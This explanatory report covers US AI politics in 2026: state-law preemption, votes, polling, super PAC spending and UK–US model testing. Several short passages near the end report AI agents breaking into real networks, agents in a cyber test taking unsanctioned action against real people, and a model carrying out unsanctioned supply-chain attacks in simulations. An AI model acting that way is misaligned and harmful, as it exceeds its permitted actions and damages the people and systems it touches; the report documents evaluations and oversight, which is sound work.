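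But blocking state laws before Congress has written a national one would remove one of the main pressures on Congress to act. Alan Butler, EPIC's executive director, argues that Congress should match the strongest state protections and let courts resolve direct conflicts under ordinary preemption rules. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and keep fraud, deepfakes and children's safety with the states. He objects even to a temporary freeze, telling Keith's panel, "Three years is a lifetime in AI."

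A good compromise would probably preempt state laws only on subjects that a federal law actually regulates. The FRONTIER Act comes fairly close to this, but a lax or badly enforced federal rule might still block better state ones. Trahan's floor is supposed to prevent that, though it would leave companies with up to 50 different sets of additional duties.

### Where the parties agree and divide

Recorded votes suggest broad agreement, but almost none of them concern duties on frontier developers.

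| Vote | Result | Subject | Limit as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| House, April 2025 | 409–2 | Intimate images published without consent, including AI fakes | A narrow harm with few defenders |
| House, May 2025 | 215–214 | Budget bill containing the moratorium | Mostly about taxes and spending |
| Senate, July 2025 | 99–1 | Removing the moratorium | Its supporters had given up |
| House, January 2026 | 369–22 | Controls on remote use of restricted chips | About China, not the safety of American models |
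| House Science Committee, June 2026 | 29–0 | Codifying CAISI | One committee; testing stays voluntary |
| House, September 2026 | 417–3 | Who pays for data centers' power | About electricity bills |
| Senate, 2026 | 57–43, with 60 needed | The same power bill | About electricity bills |

A lopsided House vote can be misleading, as the two votes on electricity show. The bill told state regulators to consider making large data centers pay for the grid upgrades they need. It cleared a House committee 52 to 0, according to Broadband Breakfast's *House Committee Approves Package to Address Data Centers' Growing Energy Demands* (2026). Senate Democrats then blocked it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). House members may have found the bill easy to support because it required so little.

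Leaders also tend to avoid votes that would split their own party, so the most divisive questions rarely reach the floor. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said in September that he hadn't seen a serious AI bill get that far. Sponsorship gives some evidence of where members stand, but they introduce many bills they know will fail, to please supporters or attract attention. When a bill has one sponsor from each party, those two may also be the only members who support it. There is still little research that codes AI bills by party, and raw counts such as CCIA's can't replace it, because a bill to promote AI in schools counts the same as one to restrict frontier models.

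With those limits, the bills and votes suggest real agreement on testing and child safety. Hawley and Blumenthal, both parties on the House Science Committee and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act all support testing, though they differ over whether it should be compulsory. On child safety, Congress enacted the 2025 bill on intimate images, and the FRONTIER Act leaves state laws protecting minors in place.

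The third is China, on which Republicans in Congress are tougher than Trump. His administration approved sales of H200 chips to Chinese customers, but in November 2026 Speaker Mike Johnson joined Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, in supporting chip restrictions in the defense bill. One proposal would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China.

Views on who should be liable when AI causes harm don't divide neatly by party. Hawley and Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, want people to be able to sue AI developers as they can sue makers of other defective products. Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, has proposed protecting developers from some lawsuits if they disclose how their models work. The FRONTIER Act would shield licensed auditors from nearly all claims over a catastrophe unless a victim could prove willful misconduct. That might persuade more firms to do audits,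 but it would also give them less reason to be careful.

The parties split most sharply over discrimination. Support for the main bill against biased algorithms, from Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts and Representative Yvette Clarke, has come from Democrats. The Great American AI Act draft had a section on preventing censorship, a common Republican concern, but none devoted to discrimination. Presidents Biden and Trump differed in the same way, and Biden's instructions on unequal effects were among the first things Trump dropped.

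### State laws by party

Democratic-led states have passed the main laws on frontier models, but a Republican came close to passing a very similar one in Utah.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Utah HB 286 | Texas HB 149 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party in control | Democratic | Democratic | Republican | Republican |
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect January 2027 | Failed in 2026 | In force since January 2026 |
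| Main target | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers | Anyone developing or using AI in the state |
| Published safety plan | Required | Required | Required | Not required |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days | None |
| Discrimination | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Bans intentional discrimination |

Illinois has since passed a frontier AI safety law, SB 315. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* places it just before the Great American AI Act draft in a fast-growing set of frontier AI proposals.

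Democratic governors have sometimes blocked or changed AI safety bills that their legislatures passed. Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a safety bill in 2024 and signed a less strict one, SB 53, a year later. Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act only after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. Most of the leading developers are based in California, which gives its governor reasons both to regulate them and to avoid driving them away.

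Texas's law instead bans using AI for certain purposes, such as encouraging self-harm or intentionally discriminating. Unequal results alone don't prove a violation, and a company usually gets 60 days to fix a problem before the attorney general can seek a penalty. The law doesn't address frontier models, but it shows that a Republican state is willing to regulate AI broadly. The 2025 moratorium would have stopped Texas from enforcing much of it.

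Fiefia's Utah bill, HB 286, is the clearest test of whether policy depends on the party or the president. It used the same threshold of 10^26 operations as the federal proposals and placed the heaviest duties on companies earning at least $500 million a year. Those companies would have had to publish safety plans and, for some chatbots, plans to protect children. The bill cleared a House committee without dissent. On February 12, a White House office told the Republican leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to this "unfixable bill", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

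The bill then failed in the Senate, and Fiefia withdrew it. It might have failed anyway, but the letter is good evidence that the White House was the obstacle for at least some Republicans. In June, Fiefia beat a sitting Republican senator in a primary by 69.5 percent to 30.5 percent, and he plans to bring the bill back. Opposing the White House on AI evidently didn't stop him from winning, though voters may have chosen him for other reasons.

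Republican governors have also resisted preemption. In June 2025, 17 of the 27, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, Trump's former White House press secretary, asked Congress to drop the moratorium. When Trump revived the idea that autumn, Ron DeSantis of Florida pointed out that an executive order can't override state law.

Their resistance is partly about power, since governors of either party dislike losing authority to Washington. A governor can therefore oppose preemption without wanting strict AI rules. But this motive also makes the resistance likely to last under a president of either party. Trump can pressure Republican legislators in one state with a letter, but winning over enough Republicans from every state at once would be much harder.

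### What the new majorities can do

Democrats can set the agenda in both houses from January 3, 2027, but they can't pass laws alone. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, which lets a minority block a vote by prolonging debate. With 56 seats, Democrats will need four Republican senators to pass an ordinary AI bill and 11 to override a veto. The FRONTIER Act will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

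They can use other powers without Trump's signature:

- **Investigations:** committee chairs can subpoena companies and officials. If an official refuses, Congress can ask the Justice Department to prosecute, but that department answers to Trump. Companies have less protection.
- **Nominees:** the Senate can reject a new commerce secretary or judge. If every Democrat votes no, Trump can't win a confirmation. Directors of CAISI and White House advisers don't need one, so he could give more of the work to them.
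- **Hearings on secrecy:** Congress can question CAISI's staff about the assessments that the administration stopped publishing, in private if necessary.

Markey joked after the election about how many subpoenas were coming. Chip exports and AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents are likely subjects. Lawmakers could also ask how the White House accord came about. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) cites a Semafor report that Mark Zuckerberg started the discussions and circulated language that ended up in the accord. Hearings can reveal information that voluntary arrangements keep private, but they can't compel a company to test its models.

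Spending bills give Congress more direct influence because the government can't operate without them. A spending bill could forbid the Commerce Department to withhold broadband money under Executive Order 14365, or require CAISI to publish its assessments. Trump could veto the whole bill, but the departments it covers would then get no new money. Democrats would still need some Republican votes in the Senate, and would share the blame for a shutdown.

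Congress can also pass AI measures as part of the annual defense bill. It passed its main AI research law this way in 2021, over Trump's veto. This works best for measures that many Republicans already support, so it suits chip controls much better than rules on discrimination.

Democrats also have to agree among themselves. Jeffries, who is due to become speaker, hasn't ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against it to protect their own authority. Chuck Schumer, the party's Senate leader, hasn't taken a position on a joint committee. A new House caucus on AI safety, with leaders from both parties, already has more than two dozen members, but it can't send a bill to the floor.

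Preemption may be the Democrats' best bargaining chip. Trump has spent more than a year trying to override state AI laws, and only Congress can reliably do that. Democrats could offer a national standard that overrides state laws on a few frontier risks, in return for compulsory audits and incident reports. Trahan's federal minimum, which states could exceed, would make the offer less attractive to Trump, while broad preemption would lose the votes of many Democrats and some Republicans.

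## Surveys and the 2026 election

Voters disagree less about AI than recent presidents have. Most Democrats and most Republicans want the government to keep safety rules, even if that slows development. They differ more over how fast AI is advancing and whether the current government can regulate it well. But very few voters choose a candidate mainly because of AI, so presidents face little pressure to act on this agreement.

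### Concern since 2023

Since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In June 2026, 52 percent of 3,488 adults were more concerned and 9 percent were more excited, according to its *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026). Concern rose from 38 percent in December 2022 to 52 percent in summer 2023, after ChatGPT appeared, and has stayed within two points of that level since.

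The total stayed steady while party and age groups moved in opposite directions. In 2023, 59 percent of Republicans were worried, compared with 46 percent of Democrats. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) reports that the figures were 50 and 51 percent in June 2025, when Pew surveyed 5,023 adults. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, show that concern rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 55 percent in 2026 among adults under 30, but fell from 59 to 47 percent among people aged 50 to 64.

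Most Americans also think AI is moving too fast. In a Pew survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, 63 percent said so (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). YouGov found the same share in July. In October, a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organization, found 64 percent (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). An ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll that month found that 57 percent of Americans think AI is bad for society (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*).

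### Support for safety rules

In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 percent of Americans wanted the government to maintain rules for "AI safety and data security" even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 percent preferred faster development even if it meant fewer rules. Gallup didn't ask which rules people had in mind. Because the question combined safety with data security, people who care only about privacy could easily have agreed.

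The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,320 adults in June and July on whether the government had done "too little", "too much" or "about the right amount" to regulate AI. Sixty-eight percent said too little and 8 percent said too much. Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026) reports that in March, Republicans were slightly more in favor of regulation than Democrats, which is rare.

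| View | Date | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | June 2025 | 51% | 50% |
| Keep safety and security rules even if AI develops more slowly | 2025 | 88% | 79% |
| Favor regulating AI | March 2026 | 56% | 61% |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | June–July 2026 | 80% | 58% |
| AI is advancing too quickly | July 2026 | 68% | 56% |
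| AI is developing too fast | October 2026 | About 75% | About 50% |
| AI is bad for society | October 2026 | 63% | 47% |

Answers to the two questions about speed suggest that the gap between the parties grew from 12 points in July to about 25 in October. AI agents had broken into companies' systems that summer, and Trump had rejected calls for a slowdown, so Democrats may have become more alarmed while Republicans followed the president. But the apparent growth may also come from differences between the surveys, since about 11 percent of YouGov's respondents chose none of the three answers on speed, compared with about 1 percent of AP-NORC's.

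Support for caution predates both Trump's second term and the incidents of 2026. In July 2023, YouGov polled 1,001 voters for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favors caution. Seventy-two percent wanted to slow AI development and 8 percent to speed it up, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023). Fifty-six percent supported a federal agency to regulate AI, and 14 percent opposed it.

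Only 13 percent of Trump's 2024 voters thought the federal government should leave AI to the market, according to Politico's *Poll* (2026), published in May. About three-quarters wanted either strict regulation or broad principles that companies would work out for themselves. A supporter of broad principles could be happy with the White House accord of September, but most advocates of strict regulation would consider it far too weak.

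Opinions on China are harder to reconcile. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a September poll of 2,051 adults, found that Americans want to slow AI development but also think the United States must develop AI faster than China. Both could happen if China slowed down too, which would probably take an agreement. But in a May poll of voters, Fox News (2026) found that six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on AI regulation, while six in ten Republicans preferred to act independently.

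If they had to choose, most voters would accept stricter AI rules even at the risk of losing the lead to China, according to *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) by the polling firm Change Research. Republicans were more opposed to regulation than Democrats or independents.

Voters agree more about state laws. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, a poll of 1,007 likely voters, half wanted states to act on AI until Congress does, and another 20 percent would let states keep setting their own rules indefinitely. Only 16 percent of respondents, and 20 percent of Republicans, would bar states from regulating AI. The institute opposes light regulation, which is a reason for some caution about the poll's wording. The result is compatible with Annenberg's finding in early 2026 that 52 percent wanted the federal government to take the lead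 and 15 percent wanted the states to, since people can prefer a national law without overriding state laws before it exists.

### Trust and the president's party

Views of the government's competence changed sharply after Trump replaced Biden. Gottfried and colleagues compared their February 2026 results with Pew's from 2024. The table shows the share of respondents with little or no confidence in the government.

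| Little or no confidence in | Party | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | Democrats | 54% | 74% |
| | Republicans | 70% | 61% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | Democrats | 59% | 65% |
| | Republicans | 60% | 53% |

Pew asked about the US government, but many people evidently had the current president in mind. Republicans were 16 points more doubtful than Democrats under Biden, and Democrats were 13 points more doubtful under Trump. A voter can therefore want the same safety rules regardless of who is president, but trust the government with them only when the party they prefer is in office.

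The change in how voters view companies is more surprising, since no election replaced the companies' leaders. Voters may have changed their views because they saw many technology executives support Trump in public. In a Pew survey of 3,605 adults in March 2025, 54 percent of Democrats trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, while 36 percent trusted the United States to do so.

These surveys can't show that Trump caused the change, because much else happened in AI between 2024 and 2026. An experiment could isolate his influence by showing people the same policy with and without his name. Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope did this in *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019) for other issues, such as the minimum wage, on which Trump had taken both liberal and conservative positions. They told some people that he supported the liberal position, told others that he supported the conservative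 one, and didn't mention him to the rest. Many Republicans moved toward whichever position they thought was his, particularly those who were strong Republicans, approved of Trump or knew little about politics. In *Party over Policy* (2003), the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen found that college students judged a welfare plan mostly by which party they believed supported it.

Opinion on AI might be even more open to this influence than opinion on the minimum wage, because the issues are newer and more technical. If so, Republicans might accept compulsory testing from Trump that they would reject from a Democrat. But Trump's influence has limits. In the summer of 2026, after more than a year of his attacks on "burdensome" regulation, 58 percent of Republicans told Annenberg that the government had done too little, though many of them may not have known his position.

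In an October AP-NORC poll, 67 percent of adults disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, the Los Angeles Times reports. Democrats have gained little from this. In the same poll, about four in ten Americans trusted neither party on AI, and only about half of each party's supporters considered their own party better equipped to handle it. Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* reports an earlier poll of 1,001 registered voters, in which Democrats led Republicans on the issue by 51 percent to 46. Fox reported answers only for the two parties, so its results don't show how many voters trust neither.

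### The midterm results

Democrats won both houses of Congress on November 3, 2026. Two-thirds of voters thought AI would harm society more than help it, according to an NBC exit poll cited by NDTV Profit. Exit polls combine interviews at polling places with surveys of people who voted early or by mail.

The Cato Institute reports lower state figures, with 58 percent of voters in Ohio, 56 percent in Texas and 55 percent in Mississippi saying AI would hurt society. All three states lean Republican, which may explain some of the difference. News organizations also revise exit polls as votes come in. The evidence that a majority of voters held this view is therefore stronger than the evidence that exactly two-thirds did.

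Data centers were the most visible AI issue in the campaign. Voters chose to restrict them in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms* (Stan, 2026). Cato points out that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio and that some only changed zoning or approval rules. Opposition had grown quickly and in both parties. Annenberg found that the share of Americans opposed to new data centers in their area rose from 49 to 61 percent between early spring and early summer. Among Republicans, it rose from 39 to 54 percent.

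Some Democrats built their campaigns around this anger. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) names Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio, and Gina Hinojosa, who won the governorship of Texas.

### Two rival campaign groups

AI companies, their investors and their critics spent heavily through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited money if they don't coordinate with candidates. Public First wants stricter regulation, and Leading the Future wants light federal rules that override state laws.

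| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Prominent donors | Dario Amodei of Anthropic | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; Greg Brockman of OpenAI |
| Spending | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress, by early count | 10 of 17 (59 percent) | 41 of 48 (85 percent) |

In its count for Leading the Future, NDTV Profit listed two races as undecided, including Republican Senator Cindy Hyde-Smith's in Mississippi, so the group's total could rise to 43.

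The success rates are very weak evidence of which group had more influence, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. Suppose a group supports 40 candidates who each have a 95 percent chance of winning and eight who each have a 40 percent chance. It should expect about 41 winners even if its money changes no votes. A group that backs 17 candidates in evenly matched races should expect eight or nine. The rates also omit money spent against candidates, and Leading the Future's best-known success came from such spending.

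In the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th District, Leading the Future, which supports the AI industry, spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but Stan points out that the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

They then became more cautious. Brockman dropped a planned $25 million donation after OpenAI employees objected. A few days before the election, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5 percent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future's biggest exception was the Senate race in South Carolina, where it spent more than $4 million on the Republican candidate, Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline".

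Tech Influence Watch, a tracker cited by Stan, counted $79 million in spending across 68 House and Senate seats, but the two groups' reported totals add up to at least $117 million, partly because they include state races. Leading the Future, for example, spent more than $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, Florida's governor-elect, who later supported state AI rules that the group's donors oppose.

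Anthropic has given millions to a nonprofit linked to Public First but said the money could not be used on elections, according to Sledge. Counting that money as campaign spending would overstate the company's direct role in the election results.

### A mandate for regulation?

Brad Carson, a co-founder of Public First, called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Two outcomes give his claim some support. The incoming House members include Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who helped design AI laws in California and Colorado, and dozens of Democrats won after campaigning against the technology industry. Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser quoted in a syndicated story on NDTV Profit, expects members of Congress to fear voters more than the industry's money.

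According to Cato, between 53 and 57 percent of voters in Ohio, Texas and Mississippi said AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote, and those voters were more likely to choose Democrats. This doesn't show that AI changed their votes, because Democrats were already more worried about AI and many of these voters would probably have supported the party anyway. Most Republicans in the CBS exit polls opposed a data center in their area but still voted mainly for Republican candidates.

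Voters also called many other issues major factors, including government corruption (about nine in ten voters) and the cost of living (about as many), according to CBS News (2026). Because people could call every issue important, their answers can't show which one decided their vote.

AI ranks much lower when voters have to choose among issues. Cato cites an October poll by the New York Times and Siena in which fewer than 1 percent of voters considered AI and data centers the most important issue in their vote for Congress, and a Gallup poll in which they ranked tenth of 11 issues. When Pew asked registered voters in July which one issue they most wanted candidates to discuss, 29 percent named an economic issue. Fewer than 4 percent named AI, so it wasn't listed in Pew Research Center's *Economic issues are top of mind for voters in the midterms* (2026). The NBC exit poll doesn't show how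 AI ranks because AI wasn't among its six options for the country's most important issue, which are listed in Adevărul's *Doi din trei americani dezaprobă activitatea lui Trump* (2026), a Romanian news report.

A national swing against Trump explains more of the result. CBS News (2026) described the election as a referendum on him, driven partly by inflation and other economic frustrations. In the AP Voter Poll of about 80,000 voters, roughly four in ten wanted to express opposition to Trump and just under two in ten wanted to express support, according to Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026). Most also wanted Congress to check the president more. That demand could encourage hearings on AI, but voters would probably have given the same answer if AI had never come up.

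Opposition to data centers also makes the results hard to interpret. A voter may oppose one because of noise, water use or electricity bills and have no opinion on whether the government should test frontier models. The election shows that politicians can support AI regulation at little risk to their careers, but not that voters elected them to pass it.

### Why agreement may not produce stable policy

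Politicians have little to fear from voters who agree with a policy but vote on other issues. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) found that only 6 percent of senior congressional staff surveyed in April 2026 expected AI and data centers to be among voters' top three concerns in the midterms. Organized donors can have more influence on an issue that few voters prioritize, particularly if they only want to stop a bill. Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesman, made the same point after the election when he said AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate".

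General survey questions also hide disagreements over specific rules, because Democrats and Republicans can both say yes to "safety rules" while imagining different laws. In the ABC poll, 66 percent of Democrats but only 36 percent of Republicans saw a high risk that AI would increase economic inequality. AP-NORC found that Democrats were more concerned about environmental harm, and Republicans about economic growth and competition with China.

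Small changes in wording can matter even more. In 2023, three in four Americans of each party told the AI Policy Institute's pollster that AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence. In October 2026, after a year of much more serious incidents, only a third told ABC's pollsters that there was a high risk of human extinction from AI. People had not necessarily become calmer, since someone can believe AI could threaten humanity without believing the risk is high. Wording matters just as much in questions about China. Only 5 percent of Annenberg's respondents expected AI to have a positive effect on "U.S. competition with China", but in the Fox poll from April, 38 percent said AI helps American competitiveness with other countries. Some of Annenberg's respondents may have thought they were being asked whether competition would become more hostile.

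Individual opinions are only moderately stable. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people twice, about four months apart. The correlation between their first and second answers was 0.64 for AI's expected impact on the country and 0.55 for local data centers, where 1 would mean that people's answers kept exactly the same relative order. Some of the movement is random error, since people often answer carelessly, but some is probably real change, so politicians may be able to persuade people.

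A president can use that room to present a voluntary accord as the safety rules voters asked for, or to describe a compulsory testing bill as a gift to China. If the FRONTIER Act, which has sponsors from both parties, returns in 2027, pollsters could test the president's influence by measuring Republican support for the bill before and after Trump takes a clear position. A sharp fall after he opposed it would suggest that voters agree today partly because most of them have never heard the parties argue about the details.

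## The diplomatic record: summits and joint testing with allies

The American position in international AI safety talks changed abruptly when Trump replaced Biden. Biden's officials signed the main statements at the first two AI summits and helped start an international network of testing institutes. Trump's officials refused to sign the statement at the third summit and argued that worrying about safety would hold the technology back. But American and British government scientists kept testing models together. The most serious known threat to that work came in September 2026, 20 months into Trump's term, when the White House asked developers to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) until US agencies had tested them.

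### Four summits

| Summit | Main texts | United States | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Declaration on the risks of frontier AI | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Leaders' declaration; ministers' statement | Signed both | Signed both | Signed neither |
| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | Refused | Refused | Signed |
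| New Delhi, February 2026 | Declaration on spreading AI's benefits | Signed | Signed | Signed |

At Bletchley Park, 28 countries and the European Union agreed that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They promised to study the risks and keep meeting, but set no rules. In Seoul six months later, ministers said they would try to identify the point at which a model's abilities would pose severe risks without safeguards. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google and the Chinese developer now called Z.ai, promised to publish their own thresholds for unacceptable risk.

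Both the agenda and the American president had changed by the Paris summit. According to ZDNet Korea's *규제보다 혁신"…美 AI 안전연구소 존폐 위기, 英 보안 중심 개편*, 61 countries signed a statement whose aims included ethical development, narrowing the digital divide and preventing monopolies. The United States refused to sign, arguing that too much regulation could hold back innovation. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety."

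Britain refused to sign for nearly the opposite reason. Its government complained that the statement was unclear about global governance and avoided the harder questions about national security. Anyone who saw only the list of signatories would have wrongly assumed that Britain agreed with Vance.

A year later, the United States and more than 80 other countries signed the New Delhi declaration. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, led the American delegation and said there that the administration totally rejected global governance of AI. Signing was consistent with that position because the declaration created no regulator and no binding duty.

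Signing a summit statement is weak evidence of how a government will act. Diplomats soften a text until most governments can accept it, so a long list of signatories may only mean that the text asks for little. None of the four summits produced penalties or inspections. The same administration looked hostile in Paris and cooperative in New Delhi, though its view of global governance hadn't changed. Signatures also don't allow a fair comparison of presidents, because the texts differed too much and Biden never had to decide whether to sign the Paris statement. A government's conduct is better judged by whether it pays for testing, gives testers access to models and acts on what they find.

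### Did safety diplomacy target American firms?

Vance complained in Paris that foreign governments were "tightening the screws" on American technology companies. He also suspected that large companies asking for safety rules wanted protection from competitors. His complaint about foreign governments has some logic, because most frontier developers are American and so American companies bear most of the burden of any rule on the most capable models. A government with no such developer at home can demand strict rules with little effect on its own industry.

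This argument is strongest against the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which binds any company that sells its models in the EU and allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue for developers of general-purpose models. The argument is weaker against the summits, which bound nobody. But voluntary texts can lead to binding ones, as happened with Biden's 2023 reporting requirements, so opponents of regulation had reason to resist the voluntary ones too.

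Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, replied at the same summit that the AI Act gave companies one set of rules instead of 27 national ones, and that safety was good for business. She also promised to cut red tape. Trump's advisers make much the same case for a single set of rules when they argue for overriding state AI laws. The Act also applies to European developers such as France's Mistral, so the burden on American firms doesn't prove that Europe was targeting them.

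The American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models in 2025, while Meta refused. Signing gave the three an easier way to show that they were complying with a law they had to follow anyway, so they may have signed without welcoming the rules.

### What the testing institutes did together

The American and British institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly, share research and access to models, and exchange staff, according to UK AISI. The agreement wasn't legally binding. That autumn the two institutes tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

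In November 2024, two weeks after Trump won the election, Biden's officials hosted the first meeting of a wider network, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, in San Francisco. Its members included the EU, Japan, Kenya and Singapore. Their mission statement set out plans to coordinate research, testing and guidance on AI safety.

The network still exists, but in December 2025 it dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain taking over as coordinator. The British government's press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025), attributes the new focus to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The change may also have made it easier for the United States to stay, since it had dropped "safety" from its own institute's name six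 months earlier.

The new purpose is narrower. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes it as strengthening the science behind AI evaluation, which leaves each government to decide what to do with the results. In February 2026 the members published a list of agreed practices for automated tests, which the US announced in NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. They met again in Seoul that July to continue the work, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*.

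Trump also endorsed direct cooperation with Britain. In September 2025 he and Prime Minister Keir Starmer signed a technology agreement under which CAISI and UK AISI would exchange staff and work together on measurement. Washington suspended work on the wider agreement that December over unrelated trade complaints, including complaints about British food standards. The institutes were still running tests together seven months later.

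In July 2026, the UK's AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, examined Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and published the results a week after the model's release. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares it with the leading American models and with GLM-5.2, until then the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) at hacking.

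| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for turning known software flaws into working attacks | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| Tasks, out of 41, in which the model could run any code it liked on the target | Not given | 0 | 20 on average |
| Steps completed in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | 11 on average | 17 on average | 28.5 on average |

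In one of ten attempts, Kimi K3 completed a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It could therefore probably break into a small, badly defended network if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. Its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. But the simulated network had no defenders, and the testers ran only a few of their usual tests because of the way Moonshot hosted the model.

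The results gave officials in both countries a quick estimate of the danger before Moonshot's planned release of the weights. CAISI published this assessment in July, so the administration's June ban on CAISI's model assessments apparently didn't cover joint tests of Chinese models. Cooperation on foreign models is easier for Trump to support because it serves national security without exposing weaknesses in American models.

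### The request to test in America first

On September 24, 2026, Politico's Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until US agencies had tested them. The Office of the National Cyber Director made the request, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models, and also explained the request by saying "Because they're American companies". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

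Anthropic had already withheld one model, Mythos 5.1, from UK AISI. The model came out on September 1, and ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that UK AISI had never before been left out of the pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. In June, a minister had told the House of Lords that UK AISI was among only a handful of organizations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable before their release.

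Reports differ on who decided to withhold the model from UK AISI. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) presents it as Anthropic's own choice, while LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* attributes it to a request from Washington. Henry de Zoete, UK AISI's director, wrote to a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had given no organization outside the United States access to the model.

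De Zoete also told the committee that UK AISI had still tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security*. This is only a partial answer, because the test took place weeks before Politico's report and the request concerned new models. It is also compatible with the American official's claim that US review already came first for every frontier model, since American agencies could have finished with Astra before the British began.

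A rule about who tests first can still leave the second tester no time before release. Suppose a developer gives the US government a model 30 days before its public release. If the American review takes ten days, UK AISI has 20 days left. If it takes all 30, the maximum in order 14409, UK AISI gets the model on the same day as everyone else, too late for the developer to fix anything before release.

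There is a reasonable security case for a short American head start. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* notes that the request came after AI systems had broken into real computer networks. Every extra tester also adds some risk. UK AISI had disclosed in 2026 that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. But American companies had similar accidents, so these incidents are a better argument for stricter precautions at every testing site than for excluding foreign testers.

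The United States also loses something when British testers are late, because UK AISI is much larger than CAISI. On September 28, UK AISI reported that in simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that others rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models had. *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), from the British think tank Chatham House, had argued in July that shutting out foreign safety institutes weakens the evidence and trust governments would need in a shared crisis.

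The White House had withdrawn the request by October 11, according to a Telegraph report relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Trump's representatives didn't immediately comment, so the public account of the reversal comes mostly from British sources. LBC credits the reversal to lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, who confirmed the next day that UK AISI could test the latest models before release.

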